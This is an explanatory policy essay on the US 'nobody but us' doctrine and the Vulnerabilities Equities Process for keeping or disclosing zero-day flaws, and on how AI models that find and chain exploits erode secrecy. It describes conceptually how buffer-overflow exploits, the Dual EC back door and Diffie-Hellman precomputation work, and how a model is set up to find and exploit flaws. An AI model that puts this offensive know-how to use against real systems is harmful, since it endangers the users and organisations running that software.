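# The "Nobody But Us" Doctrine and Government Decisions to Keep or Disclose Software Flaws Found by AI

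## The choice a government faces when it finds a software flaw

Intelligence agencies, police forces and armies search widely used software for security flaws. When one of them finds a flaw that nobody else seems to know about, the government can report it to the software's maker to be fixed, or keep it secret and use it to break into other people's computers. In the United States, the "nobody but us" (NOBUS) doctrine holds that keeping a flaw is acceptable when no rival could exploit it. US agencies weigh the two options through a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Both the doctrine and the procedure date from years when skilled people did most of the searching, but AI models can now do much of it without them.

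### From discovery to repair

In a hypothetical case, a company sells an office router, the box that passes traffic between a building's network and the internet, to hospitals, law firms and ministries in fifty countries. The router's settings page asks for a user name. The programmer who wrote that page set aside 64 bytes of memory for the name but forgot to check that the name fits. Anyone who sends a longer name overwrites the neighbouring memory, where the router keeps the address of the next instruction it will run.

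The missing check is a vulnerability, a weakness in software, hardware or cryptography that someone could use to break its security. In *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2016), Schwartz and Knake, both former White House cybersecurity officials, write that every piece of software contains vulnerabilities, most of them harmless. An analyst at an intelligence agency finds this one. It is a zero-day because its maker doesn't know about it and nothing about it is public. Schwartz and Knake explain that the name means the company has had zero days to write a repair and its customers have had zero days to install one.

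Knowing about the mistake is not enough to break into a router. A user name of 200 random letters will probably just crash it. To take control, the analyst needs an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that makes use of the vulnerability. In this case, the exploit is a user name whose surplus bytes replace the stored address with one the analyst chose, so that the router runs the analyst's instructions. Many systems make this harder by shuffling where code and data sit in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know where anything is. Attackers usually get around this with a second flaw that lets them read memory first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an account of a model built by the AI company Anthropic, describes exploits for the Linux operating system that chain together two, three and sometimes four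 flaws. An agency may therefore know of a vulnerability that it cannot yet exploit, or lose a working exploit because someone has fixed another flaw in the chain.

If the agency decides to disclose the flaw, it tells the software's maker. This is normally done through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports privately, the maker gets time to write a repair, and the details stay secret until the repair is out or a set period ends. Anthropic's procedure for flaws that its models find gives some idea of the work involved. Carlini and colleagues write that staff sort every finding and professional reviewers check the most severe ones by hand before a report goes to whoever maintains the software. The company commits to publishing the details within 135 days (90 plus 45) of the report.

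The router's maker now writes a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. In this case, one added line that rejects names longer than 64 bytes would be enough. Once the company releases the patch and announces the flaw, the zero-day becomes an n-day, a flaw that is publicly known but still open on every router whose owner has not installed the patch. The time between release and installation, called the patch gap, is dangerous because anyone can compare the old software with the new and see the added line. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, describes a recent case from research by Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks hackers. An AI research agent had found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of public disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within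 seven. A hospital that updates its router in the first few days benefits from disclosure at once, but one that takes a year may be worse off for most of that year than if the flaw had not been disclosed.

The agency's other option is to retain the flaw, keeping it secret for its own use, which the US policy document calls "restricting" it. The maker gets no report and issues no patch, so the exploit keeps working until somebody else finds or reveals the flaw or the maker happens to rewrite that part of the code. Waiting is attractive because the agency can still disclose the flaw later but can never take a disclosure back. In the meantime, the hospitals have no warning and remain exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

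### Shared products and a double mission

The choice was easier when rivals built their own equipment. Healey (2016), in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, points out that the Soviet Union used its own communications technology, so American codebreakers could attack it without putting any American company at risk. With the internet, everyone came to use similar or identical products, so a flaw that gives access to a foreign ministry's router can also give access to the router of a hospital in Ohio.

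Real cases like that of the invented router emerged in August 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a cache of hacking tools that almost certainly belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US agency for electronic spying. Several of the fifteen exploits appeared to rely on unknown flaws in security products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet, which protect American companies and infrastructure as well as foreign networks. The cache also held exploits for firewalls made by TopSec, a Chinese company with few if any American customers, and Healey notes that these caused little fuss. People objected to the exposure of their own side, so the choice is hardest for the products that both sides use most.

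Routers are also a hard case because intruders in them are difficult to detect. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025. Just over half of the exploitation that the Google team could attribute to state-sponsored espionage groups targeted security appliances and "edge" devices, the machines, including routers, that sit where an organisation's network meets the internet. Most edge devices lack the monitoring software that defenders use to detect intruders on ordinary computers, so a spy who gets into a router can stay there for a long time. This helps an agency that keeps a router flaw for its own operations, but it also makes it harder for the agency to tell whether a rival is already using the same flaw against the agency's own country.

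Schwartz and Knake write that keeping a flaw secret probably weakens security in general, while disclosing it can deprive police, intelligence services and the military of a tool. They give the example of an investigation whose only evidence comes from lawful interception through an unknown flaw. A patch would cut off that evidence, so the agency may be right to keep the flaw secret at least until the investigation ends. Some commentators reject this balancing and want governments to disclose every zero-day immediately, whatever its intelligence value. Healey quotes an opposing view from Mike Tanji, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, who argues that intelligence agencies should not put the security of the internet above their actual missions. Healey replies that several presidents in a row made internet security a national priority, and that weighing it against espionage is the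 White House's job.

The NSA has both interests. Its *Mission & Combat Support* page says the agency leads the government's work in cryptology, which includes both foreign signals intelligence (the interception of other countries' communications) and cybersecurity. The agency supplies intelligence for military operations and also produces the codes that secure American weapons. Combining the two makes technical sense because someone who knows how to break a router also knows how to protect one. But it also means that the same flaw can give the agency's intelligence side a way to spy and alert its cybersecurity side to a weakness.

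The protecting half also has a narrower job than the word "cybersecurity" suggests. The NSA's *Mission Is Just The Beginning* gives the goal as preventing and eradicating threats to US national security systems, which do not include, for example, a city hospital's router. Other departments protect civilian systems. Healey counts Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security among the defenders, but notes that Homeland Security also has law enforcement agencies and can be on both sides. In the early 2000s, the director of the NSA decided whether to keep or disclose a flaw, and these departments had no formal part in the decision.

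### How governments get zero-days

Some zero-days come from an agency's own researchers, who search products much as the analyst in the invented case did, and others come from a market. According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a private researcher who finds a flaw can exploit it, publish it, report it to the maker (sometimes for a reward), or sell it to a criminal network, a broker, a defence contractor or a government. Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden in 2013 included a budget line of $25.1 million for covert purchases of software vulnerabilities. Healey calculated that this pointed to between 50 and 250 vulnerabilities a year. This loose estimate depends on guesses about prices, and he assumed that the NSA discovered about as many vulnerabilities itself as it bought.

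Leaked files from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) show that it had purchased four of the fourteen exploits it was using against Apple's iPhone and iPad software, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*. The article warns that a purchased exploit may be exposed sooner than one made in-house, because the seller may have sold it to others, even after promising not to. A buyer who suspects this has a reason to use the exploit quickly and carelessly.

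Middlemen add to the uncertainty. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, treats zero-days as a strategic resource in the competition between the United States and China. On the Lawfare podcast, she described how the American trade works for a finder who knows no government customer. The finder goes to a broker, who may sell to another broker, and the price rises at each step, so the finder may not know who will end up using the flaw.

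Sometimes a government buys the use of a flaw without learning what the flaw is. In 2016 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) paid a reported six-figure sum for a tool that unlocked the iPhone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It bought no rights to the underlying zero-day and signed a non-disclosure agreement that barred it from finding out more. The FBI's director said this was to save money. Healey observes that it left the bureau with nothing to submit to a government review or report to Apple.

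Contractors are another source of flaws, and they can leak too. According to the Justice Department, Peter Williams, a manager at a US defence contractor, stole at least eight exploit components over three years. His employer meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies, but Williams sold them to a Russian broker that openly advertises the Russian government as a customer. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports his sentence, which did not make the components exclusive again. A government that believes it alone holds a flaw therefore has to allow for the possibility that a rival could obtain it without discovering it.

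### Why AI makes an old dispute urgent

An AI model searches for flaws in roughly the way a human analyst does, but many copies can work at once. In Carlini and colleagues' set-up, researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and prompt the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model first ranks each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain one; a file that handles data from the internet, like the router's login code, would rank near the top. Separate copies of the model then take a file each. A copy reads the code, identifies a possible flaw (for example, that nothing checks the length of the name), and tests it by running the program with an overlong name. If the result is unclear, it adds diagnostic code or uses a debugger and tries again. For memory errors like this one, a checking tool can confirm that the program accessed memory it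 should not have, which weeds out imaginary flaws. The copy then either reports that it found nothing or describes the flaw and provides a working demonstration, and a final copy judges whether the flaw is serious enough to matter. To get a full exploit, researchers have the model continue. It looks for ways past the remaining defences, tests each attempt, and adds further flaws to the chain if one is not enough. When only the finished program is available, as with many commercial routers, the model first reconstructs plausible source code from it. A thousand runs of this kind of search on one operating system cost under $20,000.

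At that price, many organisations can afford to search. Markovic cites Google's figures, which show that the number of vulnerabilities newly disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited an average of 11 zero-days a month in 2026, up from 8 in 2025. The study behind these figures, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Attackers have the tools too, and Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker the company had caught with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop.

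These figures are weaker evidence about the flaws governments keep secret than they may look. Attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, and the Google researchers attribute most of the growth in exploitation to n-days, flaws for which a patch or an announcement has already shown attackers what to look for. More importantly, a count of public disclosures cannot include the flaws that governments are keeping. The count shows that the search for flaws has become much faster, but not how often two searchers find the same flaw.

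People who trade in exploits have begun to allow for the possibility that others will use AI to find the same flaws. A zero-day has always been worth money because seller and buyer assume that only they know about it. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) argues that this assumption no longer holds for products that AI models search heavily. She calls an unknown flaw in such a product a "half-day" because it is still useful but probably not for as long. Her firm, Margin Research, works in the exploit business and has an interest in how customers price its goods, so her essay is better evidence of how exploit traders think than of how long flaws stay useful. Healey and Daniel (2026), both former officials, argue in *After the Flood* that an AI-driven flood of vulnerabilities demands changes to the US process for deciding whether to keep or disclose them. Daniel chaired the board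 that made those decisions when he was White House cybersecurity coordinator.

The agency with the router flaw may no longer be able to claim credibly that only it can use the flaw, because a rival can run a comparable model on the same login page. Its review process may not work either if AI searches turn up thousands of flaws, since officials from several departments weigh each one individually.

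## What could make a flaw usable by only one side

In 2013 Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, publicly explained how the agency thought about keeping flaws. He said some vulnerabilities take enormous computing power or another rare resource to exploit even once found, so the agency has to judge who else could exploit them. His example was a flaw that weakens encryption but takes "four acres" of Cray supercomputers in the basement to exploit. Hayden called such a flaw NOBUS and held that the agency had no ethical or legal duty to try to patch it, and that it could ethically and legally try to exploit it to keep Americans safe.

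A rival could know everything about the flaw in Hayden's example and still be unable to use it. Buchanan makes the same point in *Nobody But Us* (2017), a longer account of American electronic spying. He writes that the United States tries to secure communications against every kind of interception except those so complex, hard or inaccessible that only it can carry them out. Rivals may learn that such a capability exists, as long as they cannot match it.

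The case for this policy is strongest for products that both sides use. An agency that can tell which flaws its rivals could use can get those fixed and keep the rest, so it no longer has to choose between spying and security. Keeping the rest does not harm the public, because nobody else can use those flaws and patching them would protect only the agency's targets. Buchanan thinks this worked well for a while, in what the NSA has called the golden age of signals intelligence, but by 2017 he thought that age was ending. The policy's weak point, according to Buchanan, is that an agency has to determine that another country could not develop the same method, even though countries hide what they can do.

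### Four grounds for exclusivity

Buchanan's examples rest on four advantages: a secret key, superior computing power, privileged access and superior skill. A secret key is a number needed to exploit the flaw. Hayden's example of superior computing power is four acres of machines.

Privileged access means a position on the world's networks or in its supply chains that rivals lack. According to a leaked NSA estimate that Buchanan cites, about 90 percent of the world's internet traffic at one time crossed the United States. Most traffic from one South American country to another went through Miami. A flaw that can be exploited only by recording traffic in transit is therefore more useful to the United States than to a country with few cables. American companies also hold much of the world's data and must answer American legal demands. Internal NSA documents describe using cooperative relationships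 with particular companies to introduce weaknesses into encryption products, and The Intercept (2016) reported that the agency had targeted the two leading encryption chips.

For most ordinary software flaws, including the missing length check in the invented router, the agency relies on superior skill. It believes that nobody else will find the flaw or be able to turn it into a working exploit. American agencies have put great effort into developing this skill. Buchanan describes how the NSA intercepted the crash reports that Windows computers send over the internet, hoping that a crash would point to an exploitable mistake. But if a rival does find such a flaw, nothing else stops the rival from exploiting it. When the NSA kept EternalBlue, a powerful exploit for Windows, it was betting that nobody else would find the underlying flaw.

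### A secret key: the Dual EC generator

Encryption depends on random numbers, because a key that an eavesdropper can predict protects nothing. Computers usually make these numbers with a generator, which uses a secret number called its state to calculate a stream of values that look random. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all the later values. The NSA designed one such generator, Dual EC, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government, published it as a standard in 2006.

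Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Multiplying a point by a number means adding that many copies of the point together. Computers do this quickly even for huge numbers. Finding the number from the starting point and the result is called the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody has published a practical way to solve it on a well-chosen curve.

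The standard fixes two public points, P and Q. At each step the generator multiplies both by its state, s. It outputs most of one coordinate of sQ, and a coordinate of sP becomes the next state. Suppose whoever chose the points made P equal to d times Q and kept d secret. That person can recover sQ from the output and multiply it by d. The result is sP, because d times sQ equals s times dQ, and its coordinate is the next state.

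Ordinary numbers can illustrate this. Let Q be 5, P be 15 and d be 3. If the state is 7, the generator outputs 35. An eavesdropper who knows d multiplies 35 by 3 and gets 105, which is 7 times 15. Ordinary numbers would make a poor back door because anyone can divide 15 by 5 to get d, but nobody knows how to do that division on the curve. The real generator also omits 2 of the coordinate's 32 bytes from its output, so the holder of d has to try 65,536 possible values for the missing bytes, which a computer can do easily.

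Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007, a year after the standard appeared. They still could not predict anything, because they did not have d. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues explain in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018) that calculating d from P and Q would take a method that breaks elliptic-curve cryptography in general. By contrast, a flaw that Anthropic reported in 2026 had no key, so anyone who found it could use it. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-110HTZ5M · jsrsasign*, a software library for digital signatures also produced predictable random numbers, because it drew its starting values from JavaScript's ordinary random function, which is not built for secrets.

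The evidence that the NSA planted the back door deliberately is strong but circumstantial. In September 2013, a New York Times article based on Snowden's documents strongly implied it, and NIST then withdrew its recommendation of Dual EC. Buchanan treats the matter as settled. He adds that the agency became the "sole editor" of the specification and reportedly paid the security company RSA $10 million to rely on the generator in some products. In his view, only the United States could have done this, since few foreign companies would have trusted an encryption standard from Russia or Iran. The key kept others from using the back door, but the NSA needed its privileged access to get the generator adopted.

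### How intruders at Juniper changed the key

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, added Dual EC to its NetScreen devices in October 2008. These devices run virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted links that join offices across the internet. Juniper used its own Q instead of the NSA's. It also said it fed Dual EC's output into a second generator, which should have hidden the raw values from eavesdroppers.

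Checkoway and colleagues examined dozens of old versions of the devices' software and found that the second generator never ran. Two routines shared one loop counter. The first set it to 32, so the second routine's loop, which was supposed to stop once the counter passed 31, never ran. The same 2008 release also lengthened from 20 bytes to 32 a random value that each device sends at the start of a connection. An eavesdropper needs about 26 bytes to work out Dual EC's state, so the old length would have blocked the attack. To test their analysis, the researchers bought a NetScreen device, installed a Q for which they knew d, and decrypted its VPN connections using only recorded traffic.

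In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with another point. The only other thing they had to change was the expected answer in a self-test. From September 2012 to December 2015 Juniper distributed software containing the intruders' Q, and presumably they alone could decrypt the traffic. The output looked as random as before to anyone without the new d, so no customer could have detected the change by testing a device. Juniper's customers included AT&T, Verizon, NATO and the US government. When the company discovered the change, it first restored its own earlier Q. It committed to removing Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' results.

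Whether this was a NOBUS capability that fell into other hands is less certain than people often assume. Buchanan reports that the NSA is widely assumed to have been behind the 2008 version, but notes that Juniper denies having acted at the agency's direction. Checkoway and colleagues write that, as far as anyone knows, Juniper's own engineers made the 2008 changes, and that outsiders cannot tell whether anyone held d for the company's original Q. Jake Williams, a former NSA operator whom Buchanan quotes, concluded that the case ended the NOBUS argument "forever". That goes too far if he meant that rivals can work out the key, because the intruders never needed the old d. They needed to be able to edit Juniper's code, and someone who can do that can harm any product. The existing back door gave them an easy and nearly invisible way to do it. Building one into a program that has none usually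 takes many invasive changes, each of which someone might notice.

### The unexplained seeds of the NSA's curves

Dual EC gave people a reason to distrust other constants from the NSA. The most important were in the elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000, including P-256, the curve Juniper's Dual EC used. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) explains that each suspected curve has the equation y² = x³ − 3x + b, calculated modulo a large prime, and that the worry concerned b. To get b, the designers ran a number called a seed through a hash function, which scrambles its input. The NSA supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. It could not have worked backwards from a b it wanted, but it could have tried seed after seed until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

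Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who supplied the seeds, recalled making them from a joke sentence like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but he had forgotten the exact wording. In October 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an internal research version of the company's Claude model to work out where the seeds came from. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the employee did not mention the sentence theory and that the model solved the problem in under thirty minutes. *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, 2026) sums up the answer as "It's just timestamps", meaning that the seeds came from a standard random number generator that somebody had started from the computer's clock.

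Anyone can check this, and Valsorda (2026) did so with his own program in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. Each 20 bytes of the generator's output is a candidate seed, and when the generator starts with the clock reading for 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate is the seed of P-256.

The result limits how much choice the NSA had. One technique that cryptographers had described for hiding a weakness relied on 70 bits of freedom, or about a billion trillion possible seeds. Valsorda assumes the agency could have used any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 usable candidates from each, which gives about a billion possibilities, or 30 bits. He concludes that this rules out the 70-bit technique and leaves too little freedom for any NOBUS back door.

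The generator produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the others. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) also lists as unexplained one seed from a separate family of curves and the origin of most of the curves' starting points. Anthropic concludes that a back door is now much less plausible, which fits the evidence better than Cook's claim that the finding showed the curves had none. A billion tries could still have produced a curve with a weakness that affects one in a billion. But public researchers would have had to miss a weakness that common for more than 25 years, and most specialists had no serious worries about the curves even before the discovery. The result does not clear Dual EC, whose back door lies in the relation between P and Q and works even on a sound curve.

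### Computing power: one calculation for millions of connections

Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method by which two computers agree on a secret while an eavesdropper listens, comes closest to Hayden's example of four acres of supercomputers. Both sides use the same public prime number and base. Suppose the prime is 23 and the base is 5. One side secretly picks 6, raises 5 to the 6th power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The other secretly picks 15, does the same calculation and sends 19. An eavesdropper can see 8 and 19 but not 6 or 15. Each side then raises the number it received to its own secret power, divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 2, which they use as their key.

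With a prime this small, the eavesdropper can write out all 22 powers of 5 once and look up every secret exchanged with that prime. Real primes are far too big for a full table, but the number field sieve builds a partial one, and most of the computation depends only on the prime. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019), which updates work first published in 2015 under the name Logjam, showed how dangerous this is when millions of machines share a few primes. The team spent a week on the preparation for a 512-bit prime (about 154 decimal digits) and could then break an individual exchange in about 70 seconds.

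Most important systems used 1024-bit primes, which take far more work. The researchers could not carry out that calculation, so they estimated what it would require. Aaronson's *NSA in P/poly* puts the 2015 estimate at 45 million years of work for a single processor core, or a few hundred million dollars with purpose-built hardware. Doing the calculation for one widely shared prime would have let an eavesdropper read traffic to about two thirds of the VPN servers in the team's scan and a quarter of the servers that accept SSH, a protocol for remote log-ins. Doing it for another prime would have exposed traffic to 18 percent of the most popular encrypted websites.

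The NSA could afford this, since the US cryptologic budget for 2012 was $10.5 billion. Leaked documents describe a system that passes captured VPN handshakes to high-performance computers and gets decryption keys back. The system needs both sides of the handshake, as an attack on Diffie-Hellman would. Adrian and colleagues consider this consistent with such an attack but not proof of one, because the agency had other ways into VPNs, including software planted in routers. The need to record both sides also means that access can add to the advantage of computing power, since a rival that could pay for the computers would still need access to a cable that carries the traffic.

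By 2019 the same researchers put the cost of a machine that could prepare for one prime a year at roughly $13 million. They had deliberately estimated high in 2015, so falling prices do not account for most of the drop. Better software and a way of starting the calculation that takes less computing also helped. The new figure is uncertain, because it relies on an assumption about custom chips taken from research on a related problem, and the researchers warn that such formulas are often wrong by a factor of ten. But many governments could afford even ten times the estimate, or $130 million. If the NSA regarded this weakness as NOBUS because of the cost of exploiting it, its advantage over other governments was much smaller than four acres of supercomputers suggests.

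The 512-bit primes remained in use after the NSA lost its advantage in breaking them. In the 1990s, US export rules limited foreign customers to keys of that size, which only the NSA was supposed to be able to break. Two decades later, an academic team broke them using idle time on a few thousand processor cores, and 8.4 percent of the most popular encrypted websites still accepted them. An attacker who tampered with a connection as it was being set up could make an up-to-date browser use a 512-bit key.

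### Each ground against a rival with strong AI

Skill is the first advantage that AI erodes. An agency that claimed nobody else would find a flaw was always guessing how many capable people were looking, and where. A rival with a strong model can search nearly everywhere with little effort. The model can also write exploits, so an agency can't assume that a rival who finds a flaw will be unable to use it. One side may keep an advantage in skill while its models are much better, but only until the other side catches up.

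An advantage in computing power can end when somebody finds a better algorithm, such as one that does with a room of computers what used to take four acres. Mathematicians used to find such algorithms slowly, and now AI models look for them too. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, a post by skybrian quotes Anthropic's account of how its Mythos model found an improved attack on HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures that had come through two years of expert review. HAWK was not widely used, but in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography that is. The agency may not notice when its advantage ends, because a rival with a better algorithm has good reason to keep it secret. The seeds result is weak evidence about this danger because, as Cook points out, the search relied heavily on brute force, which is different from finding a weakness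 in a cipher.

AI weakens the advantage of privileged access less, because finding more flaws doesn't change where undersea cables run or which companies must obey American courts. But AI can help a rival break into the equipment of the companies that run the cables, which would give the rival some of the same access. Better encryption was already reducing the value of access when Buchanan wrote, because cable operators and messaging companies cannot hand over messages they are unable to read.

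Of the four, only a secret key still keeps others out after they have searched the product itself. A model that reads every line of Dual EC will find the back door, as Shumow and Ferguson did, but will still lack d. This protection requires that the discrete logarithm problem stay hard and that d be truly random. If the problem became easy, anybody could calculate d, though much of the world's other encryption would fail as well. If d's makers had drawn it from a generator that they started from the clock, as Solinas did with the seeds, a searcher could try every second of the likely years and test each result against P and Q.

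Keys are still easy to steal. The secret number d for Dual EC is about 32 bytes long, short enough for one employee to write on a slip of paper, and the NSA failed to keep much larger secrets from the Shadow Brokers. Juniper's intruders did not have to steal a key because they substituted their own. AI that is good at breaking into networks makes both theft and substitution easier.

The protection a key gives also applies to very few flaws. Someone has to plant a back door like the one in Dual EC, and an agency searching other people's products will almost never find one whose key it already holds. AI searches mostly find ordinary mistakes, like the missing length check in the router, and an agency that claims only it can use such a mistake usually bases that claim on its greater skill.

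## How the US government decides whether to disclose

An agency that wants to keep the router flaw secret on the grounds that nobody else will find it must now defend that claim to other departments. Before 2010, the NSA's director could decide without them.

### From the 2010 policy to the public charter

In 2008 President George W. Bush ordered agencies to write a joint plan for their offensive cyber capabilities, and the officials who wrote it recommended a common procedure for zero-days. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, turned that recommendation into a policy that took effect on 16 February 2010. According to Healey, the policy gave Homeland Security and other defensive departments seats on a new Equities Review Board. The policy applied to flaws that agencies bought as well as those they discovered.

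The policy had large gaps. Agencies could keep any flaw they had found before 2010 without a review, and once the board had let an agency keep a flaw, nobody had to review that decision. Healey thinks the policy probably also excluded products that neither the United States nor its allies made or used. In that case, the CIA could have kept a flaw in a Russian S-400 air defence system without Homeland Security's consent.

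For the first few years, agencies mostly ignored the policy. In *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an article in the cybersecurity newsletter Zero Day, former White House cybersecurity coordinator Michael Daniel says the NSA reviewed the flaws it found, but the reviews did not reach the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy. He says other agencies were not properly involved.

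Snowden's leaks brought the subject back to the White House. In December 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama recommended that NSC staff run the process and that the government generally get zero-days fixed quickly. The group said agencies should use a zero-day only in rare cases, briefly, for high-priority intelligence and after a senior review. Obama accepted these recommendations in January 2014, but the new policy was secret.

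The public learned more in April 2014 because of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. Heartbleed let attackers read a server's memory, including passwords and keys. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about the flaw for at least two years and had used it. The White House and the intelligence director's office denied the report, and Daniel published a blog post explaining how the government decided whether to disclose flaws.

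The post listed nine questions that officials would ask. They would ask how widely critical infrastructure and the economy used the vulnerable system, how much risk the flaw posed if nobody patched it, and how much harm an enemy could do with it. They would ask how badly the government needed the intelligence, whether it could get it another way, and whether it could use the flaw for a short time and then disclose it. They would also ask how likely someone else was to discover the flaw, whether the government would know if someone else was exploiting it, and whether anyone could patch it. Daniel took over as chair of the board, which the NSA had run until then.

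The public obtained the 2010 policy only through a lawsuit, and with parts blacked out. The government itself released the replacement, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, dated 15 November 2017 and usually called the VEP charter. The charter makes disclosure the default unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security. It says disclosure is clearly in the national interest in the vast majority of cases. It also notes that for years no other country was known to have such a process, though Britain has since published one.

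### The router flaw's route to a decision

Suppose the analyst who found the router flaw works for the NSA. Under the U.S. Government charter, a flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. "Newly discovered" means the government found it after 16 February 2010, although agencies may submit older flaws too. "Not publicly known" means the maker is unaware of it and nobody has published anything about it. Weaknesses such as a router its owner has set up badly or a device with no security by design do not count. The missing length check qualifies because it is an ordinary programming mistake that nobody else has reported.

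The NSA submits the flaw to the process's executive secretariat, which keeps the records and passes information between agencies. The submission must describe the flaw, list the affected products and recommend disclosure or retention. The charter requires the secretariat to be neutral and independent, but the NSA runs it and, in this case, wants to keep the flaw. The NSA must submit the flaw "as soon as is practicable", which sets no fixed limit on how long its analysts can study the flaw or work on an exploit first.

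Once the secretariat acknowledges the submission, it has one business day to notify the other agencies. They then have five business days to claim an "equity", meaning a stake in the decision, and to agree or disagree with the NSA's recommendation. Homeland Security might claim one because hospitals use the router, and the CIA might claim one because a foreign ministry uses it. If Homeland Security objects to keeping the flaw secret, NSA experts must hold talks with it within seven business days. If the talks fail, the agencies write options for the board.

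The Equities Review Board meets monthly, or sooner in an emergency. Its members come from ten agencies: Defense, State, Treasury, Justice, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The Defense Department's representatives include people from both the spying and the defensive sides of the NSA. If the agencies with a stake already agree, the board approves their recommendation. Otherwise it tries to reach a consensus and, if that fails, votes. The charter does not specify the majority required.

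An agency that claimed a stake in the flaw and lost the vote has five business days to appeal to the NSC. The charter sets no deadline for settling the appeal. If the board voted to disclose, the government doesn't tell the software's maker about the flaw until the appeal is over, so an agency that wants to keep the flaw secret can delay disclosure by appealing, even if it eventually loses.

If nobody appeals a decision to disclose, the NSA tells the router's maker about the flaw, within seven business days when possible. It can ask another agency to do so instead. The NSA then has to follow up so the board can judge whether the maker's response is good enough. If the maker ignores the report or moves too slowly, the government may take other steps to reduce the danger.

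Assuming each step takes all the time allowed and a month has about 21 business days, the time limits for a disputed flaw, if nobody appeals the decision, add up as follows.

| Step | Business days | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat notifies the agencies | 1 | 1 |
| Agencies claim a stake and agree or object | 5 | 6 |
| Agencies that disagree hold talks | 7 | 13 |
| Flaw waits for the monthly board meeting | 0 to 21 | 13 to 34 |
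| Agencies may contest the decision | 5 | 18 to 39 |
| Submitting agency tells the maker | 7 | 25 to 46 |

The process takes between five weeks and a little over nine in total, depending mostly on when the board next meets. It can take longer, because the charter sets no firmer deadline for the board's decision than "in a timely fashion", and the seven-day limit on the last step applies only when possible. The maker then has a report but still has to write a patch. The process should be faster for flaws on which the agencies agree, though the charter doesn't specify how much faster.

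If the board lets the NSA keep the flaw, the board must reassess that decision every year until someone discloses the flaw, the public learns of it or something else removes the danger. This yearly review closes one of the gaps in the 2010 policy. Under a separate emergency rule, any agency that discovers someone exploiting a retained flaw must report it immediately, and discussions must start by the next business day. This rule may not help much with the router, because intruders in edge devices are hard to detect.

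### What the board weighs, and where NOBUS comes in

Annex B of the charter lists the questions agencies should consider. Many are about the danger to the public, such as how widely people use the product, how much they rely on its security, how severe the flaw is, and whether an attacker could do harm with this flaw alone. The board should also consider whether a change of settings or another safeguard would reduce the risk.

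Several questions concern the patch gap. The board is supposed to estimate how likely the maker is to produce a working patch, how soon users will install it, and what share of systems will still lack it after a year or never get it. It should also consider whether rivals will use the patch to find the flaw, and whether enough American users will install the patch to offset the harm from what attackers learn.

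Officials also estimate how useful the flaw is, or might become, for spying, military operations or collecting evidence. They consider whether it works against especially important targets, whether agencies could get the same results another way, and whether disclosure would expose a source or method. Finally, they consider how relations with industry and with other countries would be damaged if people found out that the government had known about the flaw.

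For the router, most of the answers to the defensive questions favour disclosure. Hospitals depend on the router, an attacker needs only to reach its settings page, and one added line of code would fix the flaw. The strongest arguments for keeping the flaw secret are that it gives access to a foreign ministry's network and that many owners will be slow to install a patch.

The charter does not use the phrase "nobody but us", but it covers that judgement mainly through a question about how likely threat actors are to "discover or acquire knowledge of this vulnerability". The word "acquire" extends the question beyond rediscovery, since a rival could also buy or steal the flaw, as happened with the exploit components that Peter Williams sold to a Russian broker. Two other questions cover what access a rival who already knows about the flaw would need, and whether that rival would be likely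 to exploit it. A flaw that takes four acres of supercomputers to exploit would look fairly safe on the last question, even if everyone knew about it.

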